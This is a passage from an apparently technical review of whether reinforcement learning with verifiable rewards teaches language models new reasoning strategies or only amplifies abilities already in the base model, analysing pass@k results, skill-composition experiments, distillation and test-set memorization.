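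An unfamiliar format can also raise the score without changing the mathematics, and extra length can raise or lower it. If the RL model keeps writing where the base model would almost certainly stop, the base model assigns the next token a very low probability, which raises the average, but predictable text after that brings it back down.

One of SAGE's examples shows how hard it is to tell a difference in strategy from a difference in presentation. The problem asks for a list of positive integers that sum to 30, with 9 as the unique mode and a median that is a whole number not in the list. The starting model, the GRPO model and the SAGE model all decide that the list has an even number of items, include two 9s, complete it with 5 and 7, and give the correct sum of squares, 236. The researchers describe the SAGE response as more systematic because it writes the unknown items as $a$ and $b$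 and uses the median to choose them, but the starting model also writes $a$ and $b$. The GRPO response gets the median wrong (6 instead of 8) but still reaches the right answer, so an answer checker would accept it.

The researchers also looked for particular kinds of reasoning in correct AIME solutions. On average, proof by contradiction appeared in 0.7% of the starting model's solutions, 0.8% of the GRPO model's and 3.3% of the SAGE model's. This comparison is more relevant than perplexity because it concerns a recognizable strategy in correct solutions. But the starting model already used the strategy occasionally, and the researchers detected it by searching for phrases such as "assume for contradiction". The percentages are also probably based on a few dozen correct solutions per run, since there were 16 attempts per problem and accuracy was so low.

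SAGE's effect on the number of problems solved is small. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B after a short round of supervised fine-tuning. These are the pass@256 results in percent:

| Test | Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 39.3 | 40.7 | 42.7 |
| AMC23 | 95.0 | 96.0 | 96.5 |
| MATH-500, hardest problems | 78.1 | 77.5 | 79.4 |
| Minerva | 57.2 | 47.7 | 48.3 |

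SAGE's gain over its starting model on AIME is about two problems out of 60, which is about as much as the results varied between runs. On Minerva, SAGE recovers almost none of the coverage that GRPO loses. When training starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, SAGE also scores slightly below its starting model on Minerva with 64 attempts, at 77.4% compared with 77.8%. The benchmark results are therefore better evidence that SAGE reduces some of GRPO's losses than that it discovers new reasoning.

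### ProRL's longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues argue in their 2025 ProRL paper, *Prolonged Reinforcement Learning Expands Reasoning Boundaries in Large Language Models*, that long RL training can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. As Wu and colleagues summarize the argument, base models catch up with RL-trained models mainly where their earlier training was already strong, and RLVR can expand reasoning substantially in other areas. To keep the model exploring during its unusually long training, ProRL combines GRPO with a KL penalty, periodic resets of the reference model, looser limits on how much a token's probability can rise, and a rule for choosing which problems to train on.

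Wu and colleagues, including four of the eight people who wrote the ProRL paper, re-examined its findings. They gave ProRL and its base model many more attempts at puzzles from Reasoning Gym, including tasks that the ProRL paper had singled out as hard for the base model. On many of these tasks, the apparent expansion disappears because the base model catches up. In a hard version of graph coloring, ProRL solves 96% of the puzzles on the first attempt and the base model solves 12%, but both reach 100% within 2,048 attempts. When the task is to write a palindrome from given letters, ProRL's lead of 92% to 15% disappears by 128 attempts.

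Three tasks are different. In arc_1d, the model has to infer a rule from examples and apply it to a row of digits. Boxnet is a planning puzzle about moving boxes, and the answer is a structured list of actions. In graph_color_vertex20, the model colors a graph of 20 points so that no two connected points share a color. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, with the base model first and ProRL second:

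| Task | 1 attempt | 1,024 attempts | Largest sampling budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| arc_1d | 1.0 / 4.0 | 46.0 / 57.8 | 57.0 / 68.0 (2,048) |
| boxnet | 2.4 / 9.7 | 25.3 / 36.6 | 34.5 / 49.2 (16,384) |
| graph_color_vertex20 | 0.0 / 88.1 | 40.6 / 100 | 90.1 / 100 (4,096) |

ProRL still leads at the end of every row, so these are the best published cases of a lasting gain from this method. But they don't show a fixed limit on the base model, because its results are still improving. The base model solves every puzzle within 512 attempts on a version of the coloring task with 15 points instead of 20, and it may well solve the remaining 20-point puzzles with more attempts. The practical gain is still large, because the base model needs about 4,000 attempts to match what ProRL does in one.

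Over most of the range, the base model needs roughly 20 to 60 times as many attempts as ProRL to solve the same share of boxnet puzzles. For example, the base model solves 34.5% in 16,384 attempts, and ProRL solves 34.3% in 512. We would expect about this gap if RLVR had multiplied the success rate on each puzzle by a few dozen without making any puzzle newly solvable. Other explanations also fit, since the totals don't show which puzzles each model solved.

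There is also something odd about the results beyond 1,024 attempts. On arc_1d, ProRL gains only 0.1 points when the number of attempts rises from 512 to 1,024, then 10.2 points when it rises to 2,048. On the 20-point coloring task, the base model gains 4.0 points and then 35.6. With independent attempts under fixed settings, each doubling should add, on average, at most twice as much as the doubling before it. To see why, let $f$ be the probability that all attempts at a puzzle fail before the first doubling. The first doubling adds $f - f^2$, and the second adds

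$$f^2 - f^4 = f(1+f)\,(f - f^2)$$

which can't be more than twice as much, because $f$ is at most 1. Sampling noise could break the rule slightly, but hardly by this much. The results for larger budgets may come from a separate round of sampling or from different settings. ProRL leads on all three tasks at 1,024 attempts as well, so its advantage doesn't depend on these points, but we shouldn't use them to predict when the base model will catch up.

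Wu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap on the three tasks but didn't test either. The base model may be able to do each part of a solution but seldom combine the parts correctly, and RLVR may teach it to combine them reliably. Or RLVR may teach the model to write answers in the form that the checker expects. Before counting successes, they corrected some formatting, for example by adding missing spaces between the digits in arc_1d and cleaning up the lists in boxnet, so the most obvious formatting errors don't explain the gap, though less obvious ones might.

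### What the positive results have in common

All three methods are designed to preserve or strengthen rare solutions. To test the effect of the training objective, the MaxRL researchers trained models with MaxRL and GRPO from the same starting point, on the same problems and for the same number of steps. They ran a similar comparison on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a very small instruction-tuned model, with up to 50 passes through the GSM8K training problems. At the end of training, MaxRL scored 33.2% on the first attempt, compared with 29.3% for GRPO, and 83.4% with 1,024 attempts, compared with 48.8%. For a large part of training, MaxRL also solved more problems than the starting model when both had many attempts. This is good evidence that RLVR doesn't have to cause the loss of coverage seen with GRPO.

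The role of long training is much less clear. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that accuracy under lenient scoring rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when training continued for 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau. This gain doesn't show that the base model couldn't solve the same problems. In a separate test, the researchers took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right after RL but that the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token. With 64 randomly sampled attempts per problem, the base model solved all 29.

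Longer training can also reduce coverage, as it did for GRPO in the SmolLM2 experiment. ProRL trained for longer than most runs but also changed several parts of the recipe, so we can't credit its gains to length alone. Wu and colleagues make the same point about the complete recipes they compared, and say that finding the cause would require changing one component at a time.

On each of the three tasks where ProRL keeps its lead, the base model solves less than 3% of the puzzles on its first attempt, which leaves more room for improvement. But weak performance doesn't guarantee a lasting gain. The base model also starts near zero on the dice and leg-counting puzzles, yet it catches up with ProRL or overtakes it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a consensus that RL may produce new behavior near the edge of what the base model can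 do. The puzzle results are compatible with that view but don't test it, because the tasks were not chosen to lie at different distances from that edge.

If the edge does matter, the choice of training problems should too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RLVR stalls because the model produces no correct responses to learn from on the problems that most need new reasoning. A curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of training problems, might make some of these problems solvable by first improving the model on easier ones.

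The MaxRL, SAGE and ProRL results above come from models with at most 7 billion parameters that answer each problem in a single response. MaxRL leaves multi-turn training to future work. An agent that runs code, sees the result and tries again gets information during the task that none of these models had, so their results are a poor guide to what RLVR can add to such agents.

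## Tracing where a reasoning strategy came from

Suppose a solution needs five steps. The base model learned all of them in pretraining, but it takes each one with probability only 0.01, independently of the others, so it writes the whole solution with probability $10^{-10}$. If RLVR on easier problems raises the probability of each step to 0.9, the RL model writes the whole solution with probability $0.9^5$, or about 0.59.

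The easier problems make this possible. When a problem needs only one of the steps, about 8% of groups of eight responses contain a correct response that GRPO can reinforce, whereas fewer than one group in a billion would contain one on the five-step problem.

The base model already produced each step, but it practically never combined them all. Whether RLVR added a new strategy depends on whether "strategy" means the individual steps or the combination. People who disagree about that definition could still agree on every probability in the example, so sampling the base model more often wouldn't settle their dispute.

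A strategy's high likelihood under the base model doesn't show where the strategy came from. The base model may have learned it from another model's solutions, or may have memorized the test problem. To trace a strategy, researchers need to know what the model had learned before RL. Some therefore teach a pretrained model an artificial task, and others train a small model from scratch on data they chose.

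### Learning to combine known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used functions that transform strings of text. The model first learned the individual functions, then was trained with RL to predict the result of applying one after another. If $f$ reversed a string and $g$ doubled each letter, $g(f(x))$ would turn "abc" into "ccbbaa". After RL, the model could handle pairs of functions it had not seen together and chains longer than those in training. The ability carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's individual skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

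In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues add that RL on single functions alone did not teach the model to combine them. The five-step example holds only if the model always carries each result correctly into the next step. Suppose instead that it does so only 10% of the time, and that each step succeeds 90% of the time. Five steps have four such transitions, so the whole solution succeeds with probability $0.9^5 \times 0.1^4$, or about 0.00006. Training on single-step problems gives the model no direct practice at these transitions.

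*OMEGA* (2025) found the same failure in mathematics. RL on individual skills often brought accuracy on those skills above 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed on problems that needed two of the skills together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that called for a new kind of solution. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks improves the individual skills.

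*Select and Improve* (2026) casts some doubt on whether RL can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. Its problems chain together several calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. RL on chains of three to five parts improved the model substantially if supervised fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but not at all if fine-tuning had covered only the individual calculations. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

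The length of the training problems may explain part of the disagreement. If a model does every part reliably but connects each part to the next with probability 0.1, a group of eight responses contains a correct one 57% of the time for two-part problems, 8% for three-part problems and 0.08% for five-part problems. Yuan and colleagues' model could learn from short combinations before it was tested on longer ones, while the model in *Select and Improve* started RL on chains of at least three parts. RL on two-part chains, without any worked examples of them, would test this explanation.

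Even when RL teaches models to combine skills, it teaches some combinations better than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and treated each part of the resulting formula as a skill. RL-trained models generalized to more numbers and to formulas with unfamiliar structures. They learned balanced formulas such as $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on formulas such as $a-(b\div(c+d))$, where the nesting is on the right. Knowing which skills a base model has is therefore not enough to predict which combinations RL will make reliable.

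Some evidence suggests that these results carry over to ordinary problems and larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. It compared training that included chains of two problems with ordinary RL, and tested the models on chains of three. For a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 69.4% with the chained problems and 40.3% with ordinary RL. For a 30-billion-parameter model, it was 78.4% and 58.5%. These are averages over eight responses, so they don't show whether the base models could solve the same chains given many attempts.

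In all of this work on pretrained models, the individual functions or problems may be new to the model, but it has probably seen results chained together before, because pretraining text is full of multi-step calculations. RL may therefore have strengthened an existing general ability to combine things. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe raise this objection to Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

### A model with a known training history

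*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoided this uncertainty by training a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language. The language has 20 letters and rules that each replace one letter with a string of two to six letters. With the rules a → qs, q → nd and s → iq, the letter "a" can expand to "qs", then "nds", then "ndiq". Every replacement string is unique, so a program can check each step in either direction.

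The pretraining data consists of random chains of expansions and contractions, with each step applying one rule. In the RL task, the model gets an expanded word and must contract it back to the original letter. It gets a reward if the output has the right format and ends in the right letter, whether or not the steps in between follow the rules.

Responses have a limit of 256 tokens. At level 1, a solution that applies one rule at a time fits within the limit. Each higher level needs one more step than the level below, so from level 2 upwards the model has to find a shorter route. The RL training problems came from levels 1 to 3. The table shows how many of the held-out problems the base model solved, with 16 problems at each level:

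| Attempts | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 of 80 |
| 256 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 of 80 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 of 80 |

The base model failed all 32,768 attempts at the two hardest levels, so its average success rate there is below about 0.01% with 95% confidence. Abdulsalam and colleagues report that the GRPO model solves problems at these levels within 16 attempts, though they show its scores only as curves.

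The token limit creates much of this difficulty. With a higher limit, the base model might solve some of the hardest problems by applying one rule at a time, but Abdulsalam and colleagues don't report that test. The base model probably wouldn't solve them all, since it misses six of the 16 level-1 problems, whose full solutions fit within the limit. Still, the result is mainly about learning a shorter procedure rather than reaching an answer that no sequence of known steps could reach.

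Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step, so they could identify the shorter procedures. Some collapse consecutive steps into one, such as going from "nds" directly to "a". Others carry out independent steps at the same time, such as going from "ndiq" directly to "qs". The pretraining data contains neither kind. Early in RL, successful responses mostly applied one rule at a time. Collapsed steps began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations and had overtaken single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500, while simultaneous steps spread later. By the end, the model was reusing a stable set of shortcuts, since most of its collapsed steps had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

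### Why GRPO kept the valid shortcuts

For comparison, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained another copy by rejection fine-tuning, which samples responses, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. It improved faster than GRPO at first but leveled off, and GRPO overtook it by the widest margin on the hardest problems. Rejection fine-tuning also produced many shortcuts, but most broke the rules.

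The difference comes from what each method does with failed responses. Take a group of $G$ responses, $n$ of them correct. Suppose that a certain shortcut appears in $k^+$ of the correct responses and $k^-$ of the incorrect ones. Leaving out some details of the algorithm, GRPO makes the shortcut more likely if this difference is positive and less likely if it is negative:

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

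Suppose a group of four responses has two correct ones, and an invalid shortcut appears in one correct response and both incorrect ones. The shortcut's frequency among correct responses minus its frequency among incorrect ones is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning discards the incorrect responses and trains the model to copy both correct responses in full, including the one with the shortcut. With unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods would push the model in the same direction, so GRPO's advantage over rejection fine-tuning builds up over many rounds with small groups.

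### Changing the pretraining data

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied how often the pretraining chains contracted a word rather than expanding it. For instance, when three expansions and one contraction are possible, giving contractions four times the weight raises the chance of a contraction from 25% to 57%. It also makes several contractions in a row more common. RL produced the shortcuts earlier and more often when contractions had more weight, and never produced them reliably when contractions had little weight.

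To test whether the number of contractions or their arrangement mattered, the researchers made another dataset with about as many contractions as one that had led to shortcuts, but with fewer of them in a row. The model trained on it behaved much like the one trained without extra weight. So RL built shortcuts that never appeared in the pretraining data, but only when that data included enough of the sequences that those shortcuts abbreviate.

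Claim (c), about origins in pretraining, needs evidence like this, in which the researchers changed the pretraining data and observed the effect on what RL could learn. The claim may not be simply true or false, since the shortcuts depended on both pretraining and RL. The result may carry over poorly to real language models, because mathematical writing often skips steps. A model pretrained on it has already seen many shortcuts, so RLVR may have far fewer left to develop.

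### A similar test on Qwen3-4B

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits within 128 tokens. They replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless tokens, then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model what the tokens meant and how to remove one operation at a time. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solution fits within the limit, but rarely succeeded when that solution was too long, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 57 of 160 of these longer problems within 16 attempts. All 57 solutions were logically valid at every step, and each used a shortcut absent from the fine-tuning examples.

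The table lists the shortcuts. The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of these is true", so $Y \oplus Y$ is always false and $Y \oplus \neg Y$ is always true.

| Shortcut | Needed during RL | Correct uses in test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| $X \oplus (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | yes | 20 of 20 |
| $X \wedge (Y \oplus \neg Y) \to X$ | yes | 22 of 22 |
| $X \vee (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | no | 7 of 9 |
| $(X \wedge Y) \vee X \to X$ | no | 0 of 11 |

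The variable names changed from circuit to circuit, so the model can't have memorized particular strings. It also applied what it had learned to a closely related shortcut, but not to one that works differently.

The comparison may exaggerate what RL added. Fine-tuning had taught the starting model to remove one operation at a time, which probably made it less likely to skip steps than the original Qwen3-4B. The original model's pretraining data also presumably included text about Boolean algebra. Hiding the names of the operations makes that knowledge harder to use, but the model could still have recognized the operations from their definitions. Sampling the original model with the definitions in its prompt would show how much fine-tuning had suppressed skipping steps.

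### Tracing an answer format to its dataset

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on public mathematical text and up to three collections of solved problems. The solutions in each collection have a recognizable format. Those in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use two different styles of code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 use ordinary language, so the format of most of a model's answers showed which collection they resembled.

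They then trained the models with RL on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In a small model pretrained on all three collections, nearly all answers took the TinyGSM format within the first pass through the training problems. Single-attempt accuracy rose most during the same period. Pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training. A stronger penalty for moving away from the base model preserved some answers in ordinary language and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same single-attempt accuracy.

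How often a base model initially uses each format is not enough to predict which one RL will amplify. One small model initially gave 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM, but RL moved it to TinyGSM. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started with a similar mix, but RL moved it to OpenMathInstruct1, even though its TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start. Its final accuracy was also lower. RL moved the 1-billion-parameter model to ordinary language, which had been its least common format.

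A format is easier to trace than a strategy such as a proof idea, because a dataset's layout identifies the dataset. Choosing a format also doesn't explain all of the improvement, since a model pretrained only on TinyGSM still became more accurate with RL.

Zhao and colleagues' models had little need for a new approach, because all three collections included problems generated from GSM8K's training set and RL then used questions from the same set. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, the token limit prevented the familiar approach from earning a reward on the harder problems. This difference may explain why RL amplified existing formats in Zhao and colleagues' experiment but built new procedures in Abdulsalam and colleagues'. If so, whether RLVR builds new procedures depends heavily on whether familiar approaches can solve its training problems.

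### Reflection before RL

Reasoning models often check their work, notice mistakes and try another approach. Yue and colleagues cite several studies, including *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* by Shah and colleagues (2025), that trace these habits to base models, although many people first attributed them to RL. Yue and colleagues also print long, correct base-model responses that include reflection, for some of the hardest AIME24 problems. They chose these responses by hand from 2,048 samples, so the examples show that the base model can reflect, but not how often it does.

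Gandhi and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning habits: setting subgoals, verifying, backtracking and working backwards from the goal. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, some models improved substantially with RL while others stagnated, which suggests that pretraining influences how much RL helps. If a habit must be present before RL can use it, then RL is unlikely to be its source.

But a habit in the base model doesn't have to come from human writing. Zhao and colleagues point out that the Qwen developers have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in their pretraining data. If models that already used reflection generated some of that data, the base model could have learned reflection from it. Reflection in Qwen's base models could therefore have several origins.

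RLVR doesn't always increase reflection either. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B with their RL versions. The RL models were more accurate, but their responses were about as long and contained fewer expressions such as "wait" and "let's verify". Counting these expressions misses any checking that a model does without them, so the result mainly shows that they are a poor measure of how well a model reasons.

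### Distillation as a comparison

Distillation clearly does bring in something from outside the base model. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model outperformed its base model at every $k$, and they attributed this to new reasoning patterns learned from its teacher. Kim and colleagues pointed out that a teacher's solutions also contain knowledge, such as theorems the student may never have learned, and they tried to separate the effect of this knowledge from that of the reasoning patterns.

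Kim and colleagues compared three models. The first was the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the second was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose developers had trained it on about 800,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1. Kim and colleagues made the third by training the base model on solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, using only MATH problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. They reasoned that the model would learn QwQ's way of reasoning from these solutions, but no new mathematics.

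On AIME 2025, the DeepSeek model solved 70.0% of the problems within 256 attempts and the base model solved 56.7%, a difference of four problems out of 30. The base model solved no more with 512 attempts. Kim and colleagues' own model beat the base model with few attempts but lost its lead as the number of attempts grew, much as RL models do. They conclude that distillation increases the range of problems a model can solve only if it adds new knowledge, and that new reasoning patterns alone only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

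The experiment doesn't isolate knowledge well enough to support that conclusion. Kim and colleagues kept at most four solutions to each of at most 7,500 problems, so the DeepSeek model trained on more than 26 times as many responses. They also trained only on problems that the base model could already solve, whose solutions may not contain the reasoning patterns that harder problems need. A fairer test would match the amount of data and the difficulty of the problems, and vary only whether the solutions use facts that the base model lacks.

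Another of their experiments bears directly on RLVR. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter base model on correct responses to the MATH training problems, written either by the base model itself or by its RL version. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.0 | 62.6 |
| Base model, fine-tuned on its own correct responses | 74.7 | 63.4 |
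| Base model, fine-tuned on the RL model's correct responses | 80.5 | 74.2 |
| RL model | 80.9 | 74.8 |

Fine-tuning on the RL model's responses worked far better than fine-tuning on the base model's, even though both sets had correct answers. Kim and colleagues conclude that RLVR produces responses of a quality absent from the base model's output distribution. The result shows that the RL model's correct responses differ from the base model's typical ones, but the base model may still sometimes write similar responses. The researchers used at most eight of its 256 responses per problem and selected them only for having the right answer, so the test would probably have missed a few that were as good as the RL model's. Fine-tuning on the clearest or most probable of the base model's correct responses would be a stronger comparison.

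### Memorized test problems

A base model can also assign low perplexity to an RL model's correct solution because it saw the problem and its answer during pretraining. It would then solve the problem in some of its attempts, but we could infer little from either result about its reasoning on new problems.

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL improved Qwen2.5-Math on standard benchmarks even when the rewards were random or wrong, which raised suspicions about Qwen models. Yan, Li and colleagues investigated this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026). They gave models only part of a question and checked whether the models could complete the question and produce the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B showed signs of having memorized test problems. LLaMA-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B did not, and RL with wrong rewards barely changed their accuracy.

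Yan and colleagues also tracked perplexity over 150 steps of training with wrong rewards. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, perplexity fell on the correct answer but rose on the full text, including the question. For LLaMA and OLMo, both measures rose. On LiveMathBench, a newer test that they treat as free of leaked problems, Qwen's perplexity on the answers remained high. They interpret the MATH-500 pattern as a sign that RL makes memorized answers easier to retrieve while damaging the model's general command of language.

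They then looked for the part of the network responsible. They counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards. When they restored the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20, accuracy on these problems fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on Minerva. Accuracy on the corresponding LiveMathBench problems stayed at 70%.

This definition of "leaked" is too broad, because a model can get a problem wrong once by chance. When Yan and colleagues retested the untrained model on the "leaked" MATH-500 problems, it scored 78%, so it could usually solve them already. A more selective test weakened the suspected mechanism only on prompts that a detector flagged. The model then lost 19 of its 128 newly correct MATH-500 answers, or about 15%, and the detector flagged no problems from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. Memorization therefore probably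 explains some of the gain on MATH-500, but this test links only a minority of the new answers to that mechanism.

Yan and colleagues' perplexities also differ from Yue and colleagues' because they come from scoring reference answers with successive versions of an RL model trained on wrong rewards. So the results don't show that memorization caused the low perplexity in Yue and colleagues' experiment, but they make it a serious possibility. That experiment used two AIME24 problems and a closely related Qwen model, and Yan and colleagues count AIME among the contaminated tests.

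Memorization is a less convincing explanation of the pass@k results as a whole. Yue and colleagues reported that the base model also overtook its RL version for LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model in which Yan and colleagues found no sign of memorized test problems. But Yue and colleagues measured perplexity only for a Qwen model. Repeating that measurement with LLaMA, on problems published after its training data ended, would show whether the base model still assigns high probability to the RL model's solutions when it can't have seen the answers.
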